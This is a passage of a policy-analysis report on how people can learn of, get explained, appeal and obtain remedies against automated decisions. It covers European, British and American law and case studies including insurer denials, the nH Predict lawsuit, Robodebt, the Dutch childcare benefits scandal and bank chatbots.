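The value of an appeal changed by less than five percentage points as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%. Wang and colleagues had decided before examining the data to treat changes that small as negligible, and the result would also have met a stricter limit of three points. The results for explanations, audits and human evaluation from the start also stayed within five points. The value of having a human decide did not rise, and may have fallen slightly at the highest error rate.

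One interpretation is that people value an appeal partly as a sign of respect, whatever it achieves. Wang and colleagues point out that job seekers may instead have doubted that a company with a bad system would run a good appeal, or assumed that a company offering an appeal had a better system than its stated error rate suggested. The descriptions mentioned only that a review was available, not how often it changed the outcome.

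Participants may also have given little thought to how each arrangement would correct a mistake. They preferred "AI suggests, human decides" to "AI screens applicants first, human decides" by only three points, and the gap did not grow as errors became more common. Yet under the second arrangement, no human sees the applicants the AI rejects, so the human who makes the final decision cannot help someone who was wrongly screened out.

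These were quick choices about imaginary employers, and participants earned an average of £0.84 for the whole survey. They had to choose one of the two systems even if they disliked both. They also didn't have to spend time on an appeal or risk its failure, as they would with a real one. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what people prefer when they compare descriptions, but not of how many would appeal.

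An employer cannot assume that people accept its AI hiring system because they keep applying, since people who need work may not feel able to refuse. On a five-point scale, participants rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on average, but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8% considered it illegitimate but intended to apply anyway.

### Whether a wrong decision gets corrected

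People value being heard even when it changes nothing, and an organisation could exploit this. Wang and colleagues cite research, going back to a 1990 study by Lind and others, in which people judged a procedure fairer if they could express their views, even when the decision had already been made. They also cite an experiment by Dietvorst and others, in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustments allowed were too small to improve the forecasts much.

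A bank could therefore make its refusals seem fairer by letting applicants explain their circumstances to a chatbot whose records nobody reads.

People also need evidence to get a decision changed. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that a refused loan applicant should, for example, be able to compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. In the legal cases it draws on, only one of the 11 challengers without access to evidence succeeded. People with stronger cases may have found it easier to get evidence, so the figure does not prove that access would have changed the result for the other ten.

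An experiment could separate these possibilities without a real bank. Researchers could offer participants a bonus for passing a short test, then record some of the passes as failures. They would randomly assign each participant who was refused the bonus to receive a letter of explanation, a chatbot that could only explain the result, or a chatbot that could show them their recorded answers and send a complaint to someone able to correct them. Because the researchers would know which refusals were wrong, they could count how many of the wronged participants noticed the mistake, complained and received the money. They would then pay the other participants they had wronged.

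The researchers would also need to count the people who had failed but won a bonus on appeal. A reviewer who granted every appeal would correct every mistake she saw, but would be no better at telling good complaints from bad ones than a reviewer who refused them all. If the researchers also asked participants how fairly they felt treated, they could check whether the kind of conversation that felt fairest was also the one that most often got bonuses to people who had been wrongly denied them.

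## Legal duties to explain decisions and hear challenges

A bank can stop talking to the applicants it refuses if it finds doing so expensive, unless the law requires it to continue. European, British and American law each require parts of this conversation, but they differ on which parts and on whether the duty still applies when a human takes part in the decision.

### What European data protection law requires

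Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

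If the bank relied on the contract or on her consent, the loan applicant would have rights at each stage of the dialogue:

| Stage | What the bank owes her | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | To tell her that software makes the decision | 13, 14 |
| Reasons | A copy of her data and "meaningful information about the logic involved" | 15 |
| Hearing | A chance to express her point of view and contest the decision | 22 |
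| Human review | Intervention by a person | 22 |
| Remedy | Correction of wrong data, and compensation if a breach of the rules harmed her | 16, 82 |

The bank must normally respond to her requests within a month, and must give its reasons if it refuses to act. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer must also have the authority and ability to change the decision, which would rule out someone in the position of Vallor and Vierkant's airline desk agent.

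The father's position differs slightly, because a benefits agency would probably rely on a national law that authorises automated decisions. That law must contain its own safeguards, including at least human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. Article 22 does not apply if the employee does more than rubber-stamp the recommendation. Yet in a study by He and colleagues, participants acting as loan officers often abandoned correct answers after reading a system's explanation of its wrong advice. An applicant could therefore lose her Article 22 rights because an employee carefully considered her case, even if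 the system persuaded the employee to make the wrong decision.

### When a score is already a decision

Many lenders buy scores from credit agencies, which makes it unclear who owes the explanation. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose which facts it had used or how much each one counted. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

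If the court had accepted that only the lender made a decision, nobody would have had to explain the score. SCHUFA could have said it had made no decision, and the lender generally would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan almost every time an applicant had a low score. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applied, and the German court doubted that the national law SCHUFA relied on was valid.

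The ruling weakens an excuse that Bamboo Health also uses when it says its opioid scores only aid doctors. A European patient in Kathryn's position could argue that a score doctors nearly always follow is already a decision. But she would need evidence that doctors use it this way, and one doctor's refusal would not be enough. The court left the question of trade secrets for a later case.

### The ten-euro phone contract

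That case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It then gave CK no further information, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided the agency had already done enough.

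CK sued again, and the judge appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned her on each factor, and other people's scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the agency's answer. She had good reason to check it, because the information the agency had sent her suggested that her credit was very good, although its actual assessment had lost her the contract.

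In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU resolved a long academic dispute over whether the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of a decision. The GDPR mentions such an explanation only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which is not binding by itself. Some scholars had concluded in 2017 that people were entitled to learn how a system worked in general but not why it had reached a particular decision about them. The court found "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result, because people cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand.

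The court requires the explanation to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so it must be faithful, in the sense used for testing models, and not merely plausible. It must also be concise and intelligible, so a formula or a list of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation can easily miss a mistake in the record, but the court also noted that people have a separate right to see and check their data.

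The court ruled that an organisation claiming a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then balances the interests and decides how much the affected person may see. It also ruled that a country may not decide the outcome in advance, as Austria had done with a law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The authority or court, rather than the organisation, therefore decides whether the secret is genuine, but the affected person still has to trust its judgement.

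This ruling came more than five years after CK's first victory, and the case then went back to Vienna. Few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for that long.

### A new right with an uncertain starting date

The EU's AI Act partly fills the gap left by the word "solely". Its Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), the system must be on the Act's main list of high-risk uses (Annex III). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

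Annex III includes credit scoring, eligibility for essential public benefits and the triage of emergency patients. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk under a different annex, which covers regulated products such as medical devices, so the patient disabled by a misdiagnosis would often have no right under Article 86. The article also does not give anyone a hearing, a human reviewer or a remedy.

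Negotiators added Article 86 late in the drafting, according to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026). The paper uses credit scoring to argue that current methods of generating explanations are inadequate and that lawyers should read "explanation" broadly enough to include a justification. That reading would help loan applicants, but no Court of Justice ruling yet supports it.

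It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 86. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, so the right formally already applies. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk now start on 2 December 2027. Until then, a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

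The amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the new rules start only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but a bank that leaves its existing scoring model unchanged has no such deadline.

The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide their case is also in the postponed part of the Act. Someone like Kathryn, who did not know that software was involved, might therefore have a right to an explanation for over a year before anyone had to tell her about the software. A chatbot, by contrast, must make clear that it is an AI system unless this is obvious. That duty has applied since August 2026 whatever the system's risk class, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains.

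A second Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the European Commission's proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into something weaker. EDRi welcomed an early draft from the member states that seemed to remove this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks must wait until the European Parliament has agreed its own. Article 22 remains unchanged for now.

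### Britain's change of approach

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which apply to decisions made since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a shift from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The law firm Littler notes that the main restriction now covers only significant decisions that use special category data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

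A British bank can therefore refuse the loan automatically without fitting the decision into one of the EU's three exceptions. It must still give the applicant information about the decision, let her respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. These safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision, so the British test has the same problem as the EU's word "solely". On 31 March 2026 the data protection regulator began consulting on guidance about the new rules.

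Since June 2025, the Act has also required organisations to make only a reasonable and proportionate search when someone asks for her data. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* reports that they have also had a statutory duty to handle data protection complaints since 19 June 2026. They must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days, look into it and tell the person the outcome. But the duty concerns the use of personal data, so a bank could deal properly with her complaint about the missed payments and still refuse the loan.

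### Credit refusals and appeals in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must give the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not specific enough. But the official commentary on the regulation allows a lender to name a factor without saying how or why it counted against her, so a notice can say "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

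The Fair Credit Reporting Act may be more useful to the loan applicant. If the bank relied on a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied it. She can then get a free copy and dispute any errors, such as the two missed payments that were not hers. The agency must usually investigate within 30 days. Even if it corrects the report, the bank does not have to reconsider its decision, so she would probably have to apply again.

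The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 about credit decisions made with complex algorithms. It told lenders that they must give specific reasons however complex the model is, and that ticking the closest reason on a sample form is not enough if it is not the real one. Such guidance is easy to reverse, and the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it applies with or without the circulars. Without firm guidance, though, a lender can more easily argue that a vague reason is specific enough.

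Some states require more than a statement of reasons. Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, lets people question the result of automated profiling, learn the reason for it and, where feasible, find out what they could do to get a different decision. If the data was wrong, they can have it corrected and the decision reassessed. This combines explanation, recourse and contestation in one right. But the law exempts banks and government agencies, so neither the loan applicant nor the father could use it against the organisation that refused them.

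From January 2027, California's rules will require many businesses to let people opt out of significant automated decisions, unless the business offers an appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the result. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that included an appeal, with human review where technically feasible, but in 2025 its legislators postponed the law's start date.

### Whether a chatbot's promise counts

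None of these laws directly settles what happens when the answer itself is wrong. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it also linked to a page on the airline's website which said that the airline did not give such reductions after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied, but did not receive the reduction.

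Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason for a customer to have to check one part of the website against another. In Sparrow and Flenady's terms, the tribunal made the airline vouch for its machine, and it ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

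The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on its answer. It did not hold that the chatbot had made a binding offer, so the ruling is narrower than headlines suggested. Small claims decisions of this kind also do not bind other courts.

Suppose the bank's chatbot wrongly tells the loan applicant that she will be approved next year if she pays on time. Under the tribunal's reasoning, she would have to show what she had lost by relying on that answer. She might recover a fee she had paid because of it, but she probably would not get the loan.

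The father might do worse in the United States. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a government employee had given a retired navy worker wrong advice about how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. He followed the advice and lost six months of payments. The US Supreme Court held that he could not get them, because the government may not pay money that Congress has not authorised, whatever its employees say. An American benefits agency could probably rely on the same rule if its chatbot gave the father wrong advice. People who rely on a wrong answer may therefore have no remedy, which is a good reason for the agency to have a person confirm important answers.

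### Do these rights ask too much of machines?

Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) argue in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* that principles such as transparency and explainability have little effect unless someone has to answer for ignoring them. They distinguish information that an organisation publishes unprompted from information that people demand when they want to understand or challenge a decision. A declaration of ethical principles may encourage organisations to publish information, but to get it on demand, people need to know who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards and through what mechanism. The answers also determine how much transparency is necessary, because an explanation for a regulator can be more technical than one for a loan applicant.

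CK's case partly supports them, since Dun & Bradstreet is unlikely to have disclosed more under a voluntary code. But CK had a right, an order from the regulator and a final judgment, and the city of Vienna still accepted the agency's silence. An enforceable right therefore also depends on an enforcer who examines the answer critically.

Critics object that explanation rights hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that human decision-makers can usually offer only the kind of reasons people give one another every day, and that software should not have to do more. For example, a loan officer may not know why he distrusted an applicant, and nobody expects him to explain what happened in his brain.

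The Court of Justice asks for a short, intelligible account of which factors counted in a decision and how, which a competent loan officer should also be able to give. The objection is a good one against demanding a model's complete workings, but the Court does not demand them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* also concedes that where nobody can explain each decision, organisations could instead publish the system's principles, send short letters giving reasons, and offer to review decisions on a published timetable.

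Critics also rightly object that Article 22 lets an applicant refused by software demand an explanation, but not one refused by a prejudiced loan officer. The difference has some justification, since a flaw in one model can affect every applicant, while a loan officer's prejudice affects only the applicants he sees. But the American credit rule shows that a legislature can remove the inequality by requiring reasons whether a person or software makes the decision. That seems better than exempting software because people have to explain less. It would also end disputes about whether an employee was meaningfully involved.

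Elsewhere, people may have no comparable right. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), India's data protection law entitles people to a summary of their data and of what an organisation does with it, but not to any information about a decision.

### Which duties apply where

The table covers the main duties as of December 2026. The EU column assumes that Article 86 becomes fully usable in December 2027.

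| Sector | EU | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | GDPR rights if software decides alone or its score is decisive; Article 86 for emergency triage but usually not for diagnosis | Safeguards for fully automated decisions, with tighter limits because they use health data | Appeals against most health insurers' refusals to pay, but few rights to challenge a doctor's use of a score |
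| Public services | GDPR rights through safeguards in national law; Article 86 for essential benefits | The same safeguards; reconsideration and then a tribunal appeal for most benefit decisions | Hearings for many benefits, including before an agency stops welfare payments |
| Finance | GDPR rights, including against a credit agency; Article 86 for credit scoring | The same safeguards | Specific reasons for a refusal, and a right to dispute errors in a credit report |

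The strongest requirement for an actual exchange applies to public services and long predates AI systems. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials could not stop someone's welfare payments before giving him a chance to appear in person, present his case and question the witnesses against him. That ruling would not directly protect the father, because it concerns payments already being made and his claim was rejected at the start. In Britain he could ask the agency to reconsider and then appeal to a tribunal, where he could show a judge the trust document and explain whose money it was.

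Among the rules written for automated decisions, the GDPR and its British successor come closest to requiring a dialogue. The applicant may state her case, a person must consider it if she asks, and the organisation must respond. But neither law expressly requires the reviewer to answer her particular argument or entitles her to question the reply. If the bank had already explained the score, it might comply by having a manager read her letter and send back two sentences upholding the refusal.

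## What happened when people challenged deployed systems

People who challenged deployed systems had to learn of the decision, get reasons for it, reach someone who could change it, and obtain a remedy. A right to contest a decision does little to help someone who never learns of the decision or who gives up after a long exchange with a chatbot. Most of the systems they challenged combined software with human staff, so it is often hard to tell which made a particular mistake.

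### Insurance refusals in the United States

American health insurers can deny a claim after treatment, which leaves someone with a bill. They can also refuse a request for prior authorization, which is approval before treatment, and the patient must then pay for the care or go without. Insurers use AI to review some of these requests, but the published figures do not separate the AI-reviewed requests from the rest.

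Two reports by the health policy organisation KFF analyse figures that insurers report to the government. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers claims under policies bought through the federal website HealthCare.gov. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers requests for approval under Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's own insurance for older and disabled people. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined how 19 Medicare Advantage insurers handled requests for three kinds of care after a hospital stay in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

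| What the insurer refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov claims after treatment, 2024 | Under 1% | About a third |
| All Medicare Advantage requests for approval, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7%, at least in part |
| Admission to a skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| Admission to a rehabilitation facility, June 2024 | About a third | 43% |
| Admission to a long-term hospital, June 2024 | About a third | 36% |

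HealthCare.gov insurers denied about 85 million claims from providers in their networks, and patients appealed about 263,000 of those denials. Many of the other denials may not have been worth appealing. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim, and sometimes the insurer paid a new claim for the same treatment. But many people also do not know their options. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 34% of people with these policies knew they had a right to an outside review. At least 5,881 appeals reached outside review in 2024.

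The most common reason insurers reported for denying claims was "Other", at 36%. The denial letter a patient receives may give more detail, but a regulator looking for a faulty rule would learn almost nothing from these reports. According to KFF, the federal government has not used them for oversight.

Medicare Advantage patients appeal more often and usually win. In 2024 roughly 380,000 of their appeals succeeded, but about 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged.

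### What a high success rate means

Patients or their doctors appealed 18 of every 100 refusals of nursing care and won about 17 of those appeals, or 95%. Nobody reviewed the other 82 refusals, so the 95% rate may not hold for all refusals. Even if every successful appeal exposed a mistake, anywhere from 17 to 99 of every 100 refusals could have been wrong.

People who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, or a doctor or relative willing to do the paperwork. The sickest patients may have the best cases but be too weak to argue them. The share of appeals that succeed could therefore overstate or understate the true error rate, and a better method is to review a random sample of all refusals, whether or not anyone appealed. The inspector general did this for a week of Medicare Advantage refusals in June 2019 and reported in 2022 that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's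 rules. Patients won more than 80% of their appeals in 2022. The gap suggests that appeals attract unusually strong cases, or that insurers also reverse refusals that were correct based on the documents they had at the time.

KFF mentions the second possibility. A doctor may forget to attach a record and then send it with the appeal, as the father could send the benefits agency his trust document. The insurer's initial refusal would then be defensible, but the insurer could have asked for the record first.

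A low success rate on appeal is just as ambiguous. In the inspector general's review, the share of appealed rehabilitation refusals that insurers reversed ranged from 14% to 86%. An insurer at 14% might make careful decisions in the first place, or it might uphold its refusals without properly reviewing them. The insurer itself hears these appeals, so a failed appeal does not prove that the refusal was right.

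UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, is the extreme case. Two senators on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) noted in a letter to its chief executive that it had reversed 99.7% of the nursing facility refusals that patients appealed. Healthcare Dive attributes the high overall rate largely to UnitedHealthcare, which received 42% of the appeals. But for the overall rate to be 95%, the other insurers must have reversed about 92% of theirs. At these rates, whether a patient gets the care depends mostly on whether anyone appeals.

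An insurer has a financial reason to tolerate this. A stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare $16,000 on average in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. If an insurer refuses 100 such stays and reverses every refusal that patients appeal, it still avoids paying for the 82 that nobody appealed. This doesn't prove that any insurer refuses care to save money, but a generous appeals process can coexist with many wrong refusals and even make them look harmless.

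The inspector general recommended that the agency that runs Medicare fix whatever in the first reviews was causing so many reversals. The agency did not clearly agree or disagree.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate and other patients or their families sued in November 2023 over nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. nH Predict estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients.

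Judge John Tunheim set out their allegations in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). They allege that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from it. They also allege that the company knew the program was inaccurate, because patients won over 90% of their appeals against claim denials. The "90% error rate" in many news reports comes from this figure, which, like the 95%, leaves out everyone who did not appeal. The plaintiffs put the share who appealed at about 0.2%.

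UnitedHealth denies using the program to decide what it covers. According to Snowbeck's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, the company says its medical directors make those decisions and the tool helps staff plan care. No court has decided who is right. The inspector general's figures cannot settle the dispute either, because they concern admission to a facility, while people like Lokken lost coverage during a stay.

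These patients knew they had lost their coverage, because the insurer has to send a notice. They were less likely to know that software might be involved, since UnitedHealth's insurance documents said that clinical staff and physicians made the decisions. They could appeal through four levels, from an independent reviewer to a federal appeals council.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth made this process useless in two ways. When a patient won an appeal, the company soon sent another denial, so she had to keep appealing until she gave up. If an appeal neared the last level, the company paid, which ended the case before a court could hear it. Patients normally have to finish all four levels before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Judge Tunheim let them proceed anyway because, on the facts they alleged, finishing would have been futile and the delay could cause harm that later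 payment would not repair.

If the first allegation is true, appeal statistics have another weakness, because a patient who wins three appeals and gives up after the fourth denial counts as three successes. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients it had refused again after a successful appeal, a figure insurers do not routinely publish.

Humana, which faces a similar lawsuit over the same program, argued in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) that the plaintiffs' own successful appeals proved that the process was not futile. This is a poor answer for patients who have to win every few weeks, because one successful appeal did not settle whether they could stay.

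Delay does more harm here than in a dispute over a loan. An insurer that ends coverage during a stay usually has to give only two days' notice. The patient must then find the money, leave, or stay and risk a bill she cannot pay. If she leaves and gets worse, reversing the decision a month later will not restore her health.

Responsibility is also divided. A contractor may refuse care and the insurer may reverse the refusal, while the doctor who recommended the care does not decide coverage. naviHealth handled half of the requests for nursing facility admission in the HHS OIG review. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. Each organisation can say another is responsible, as in Kathryn's case. The senators' subcommittee had earlier found that insurers insisted a human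 made every final denial, but that employees may have been under pressure to follow the software.

The plaintiffs got an enforceable right to information about nH Predict only by suing. In March 2026, more than two years after they sued, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the program's design, purpose and use, and about the work of the company's internal AI review board (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth did not have to disclose the program's data, rules or source code. It told the court that naming everyone involved in ending coverage would mean identifying thousands of current and former employees.

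The two surviving claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide. A court could rule on them without deciding whether Lokken needed more rehabilitation. By August 2026 the parties were still arguing over evidence and defences, and the plaintiffs had not yet asked permission to represent other patients, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026). Nobody has won a remedy through the case so far.

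In a similar dispute, members of the insurer Cigna allege that an automated tool let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that they asked in October to represent three million people, arguing that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case. If the allegation is accurate, a doctor formally made each decision but could not have read the files.

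### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used much simpler software. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the annual income in their tax records. Where it could not explain a difference, it calculated some debts by spreading the annual income evenly over the year.

Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, then stopped work and claimed a benefit for the other half. She correctly reported no income while on the benefit. Her tax record shows A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights. Robodebt would treat her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight on the benefit, and would demand some of the benefit back. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the Royal Commission on the scheme says students were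 particularly exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

Robodebt would have sent the student a letter, and if it reached her, she could have replied through an online portal, so the system allowed a kind of dialogue. But the government had reversed the burden of proof. Previously, staff examined the file and asked employers for information before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the income figure, or the system would automatically raise a debt and possibly a 10% penalty, according to a passage from the Royal Commission's report on Self-Employed Australia's website. Like the dialogue game for doctors, Robodebt treated silence as acceptance, but it applied this rule to people who might have moved house or who no longer had payslips from years before.

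An official defended the change before a Senate committee, saying it made things easier. In evidence quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, she said the department used to go to employers when people had difficulty, and was now trying to remove the need for anyone to do so. However, someone still had to find the payslips.

People struggled to get reasons or to reach anyone. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the letters at first omitted the scheme's helpline number, so people waited in long queues on general lines. They also had trouble getting a clear explanation of the debt, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*. The Senate committee heard of letters that never arrived, income data that was impossible to understand and a portal that was hard to use. Many people felt overwhelmed and lacked the confidence to object.

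Better explanations would have helped only partly. The calculation was easy to describe accurately, and the student might have fully understood that the department had averaged her income. But averaging could not prove she owed anything. She needed someone with the power to reject the method, and the helpline staff did not have it.

From 2017, some people challenged their debts before Australia's administrative appeals tribunal, where members ruled in individual cases that an averaged income could not establish a debt. The department applied each ruling to the person concerned, did not appeal, and kept averaging other recipients' incomes. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not cite them. The dispute ended only after a former student, Deanna Amato, went to the Federal Court, where the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was invalid.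 Hundreds of individual corrections had not led to the global contestation that Dejl and colleagues describe, in which one person's complaint changes the rule for everyone.

*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission, estimated that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government had pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. In her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner found it disheartening that neither the ombudsman nor the tribunal had hindered the scheme. People had taken complaints to both, and both are the kind of forum that Bovens requires.

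The remedies came late and in stages. The government refunded or cancelled debts, and a class action settlement added A$112 million in 2021. Lawyers for the victims later appealed against that settlement, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments run from October 2026 to March 2027, while people who want an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028. Only those who registered by May 2026 can receive anything, so the remedy, too, depends on people reading and answering a notice. SBS puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

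### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority paid parents childcare benefit in advance and checked their entitlement later. Parents had to pay part of the costs themselves. If they could not prove they had paid their full share, officials could reclaim the whole year's benefit. A parent who could not account for a few hundred euros might therefore owe tens of thousands.

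Software helped decide whom officials checked. From 2013 a model gave applications a risk score, and not having Dutch nationality could raise it. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who then examined a high-scoring application received no information about why the model had selected it. They therefore could not have given the parent a reason, the situation Coeckelbergh warns about. Like the Australian student, the parent had to prove her innocence, but she did not know what had made her look suspicious.

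Parents who objected often waited a very long time for a decision. Some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. In 2017, the National Ombudsman investigated the treatment of more than 200 families and recommended compensation, but the tax authority did not pay it at the time. The courts were little help because the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A parent could get a patient hearing from an independent judge and still lose, because the judge applied the same rule as the official.

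The Dutch case weakens trust in appeals more than Robodebt does, because Dutch judges themselves ruled wrongly for years. In Australia, tribunal members often ruled correctly, but the government applied each ruling only to the person who had appealed. In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts in a report whose title means "unprecedented injustice". Early estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, and the government later recognised many more.

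The cabinet resigned in January 2021, a far more severe consequence than most accountability relationships lead to. Two months later, the prime minister's party won the most seats in the general election. The government promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each, but it had to assess tens of thousands of applications, and many families waited years for a full settlement.

A benefits agency can also collect a disputed debt more easily than a private company can. It can deduct money from a person's later benefits or keep their tax refund, so they may lose the money before anyone hears their objection. When the rule itself is wrong, the agency does this to thousands of people at once, and their complaints overwhelm the staff who should answer them.

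### Bank chatbots and the missing way out

By 2023 the ten largest American commercial banks all used chatbots in customer service, and about 37% of the US population used a bank's chatbot in 2022. In June 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a review of the market and of public complaints. It describes "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats the same unhelpful replies and offers no way to reach a person.

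One complainant received a demand for a debt he said he did not owe. The company's chatbot kept telling him to log in, but he had no account because he had never been a customer. The loan applicant with someone else's missed payments could easily get stuck in the same loop. The chatbot's designers had assumed that anyone with a question would be a customer, but non-customers are the people most likely to have found a case of mistaken identity.

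An agent told another customer, who was trying to dispute a transaction, that the bank would open a case and credit the money within 48 hours, but it did neither. A second agent confirmed that the first had not opened the dispute, made the same promise, and could not supply a case number. By the time of the complaint, the customer was talking to a third agent. These agents may have been people following a script. Whether or not they were, the customer could explain the problem each time, but the bank's records did not change.

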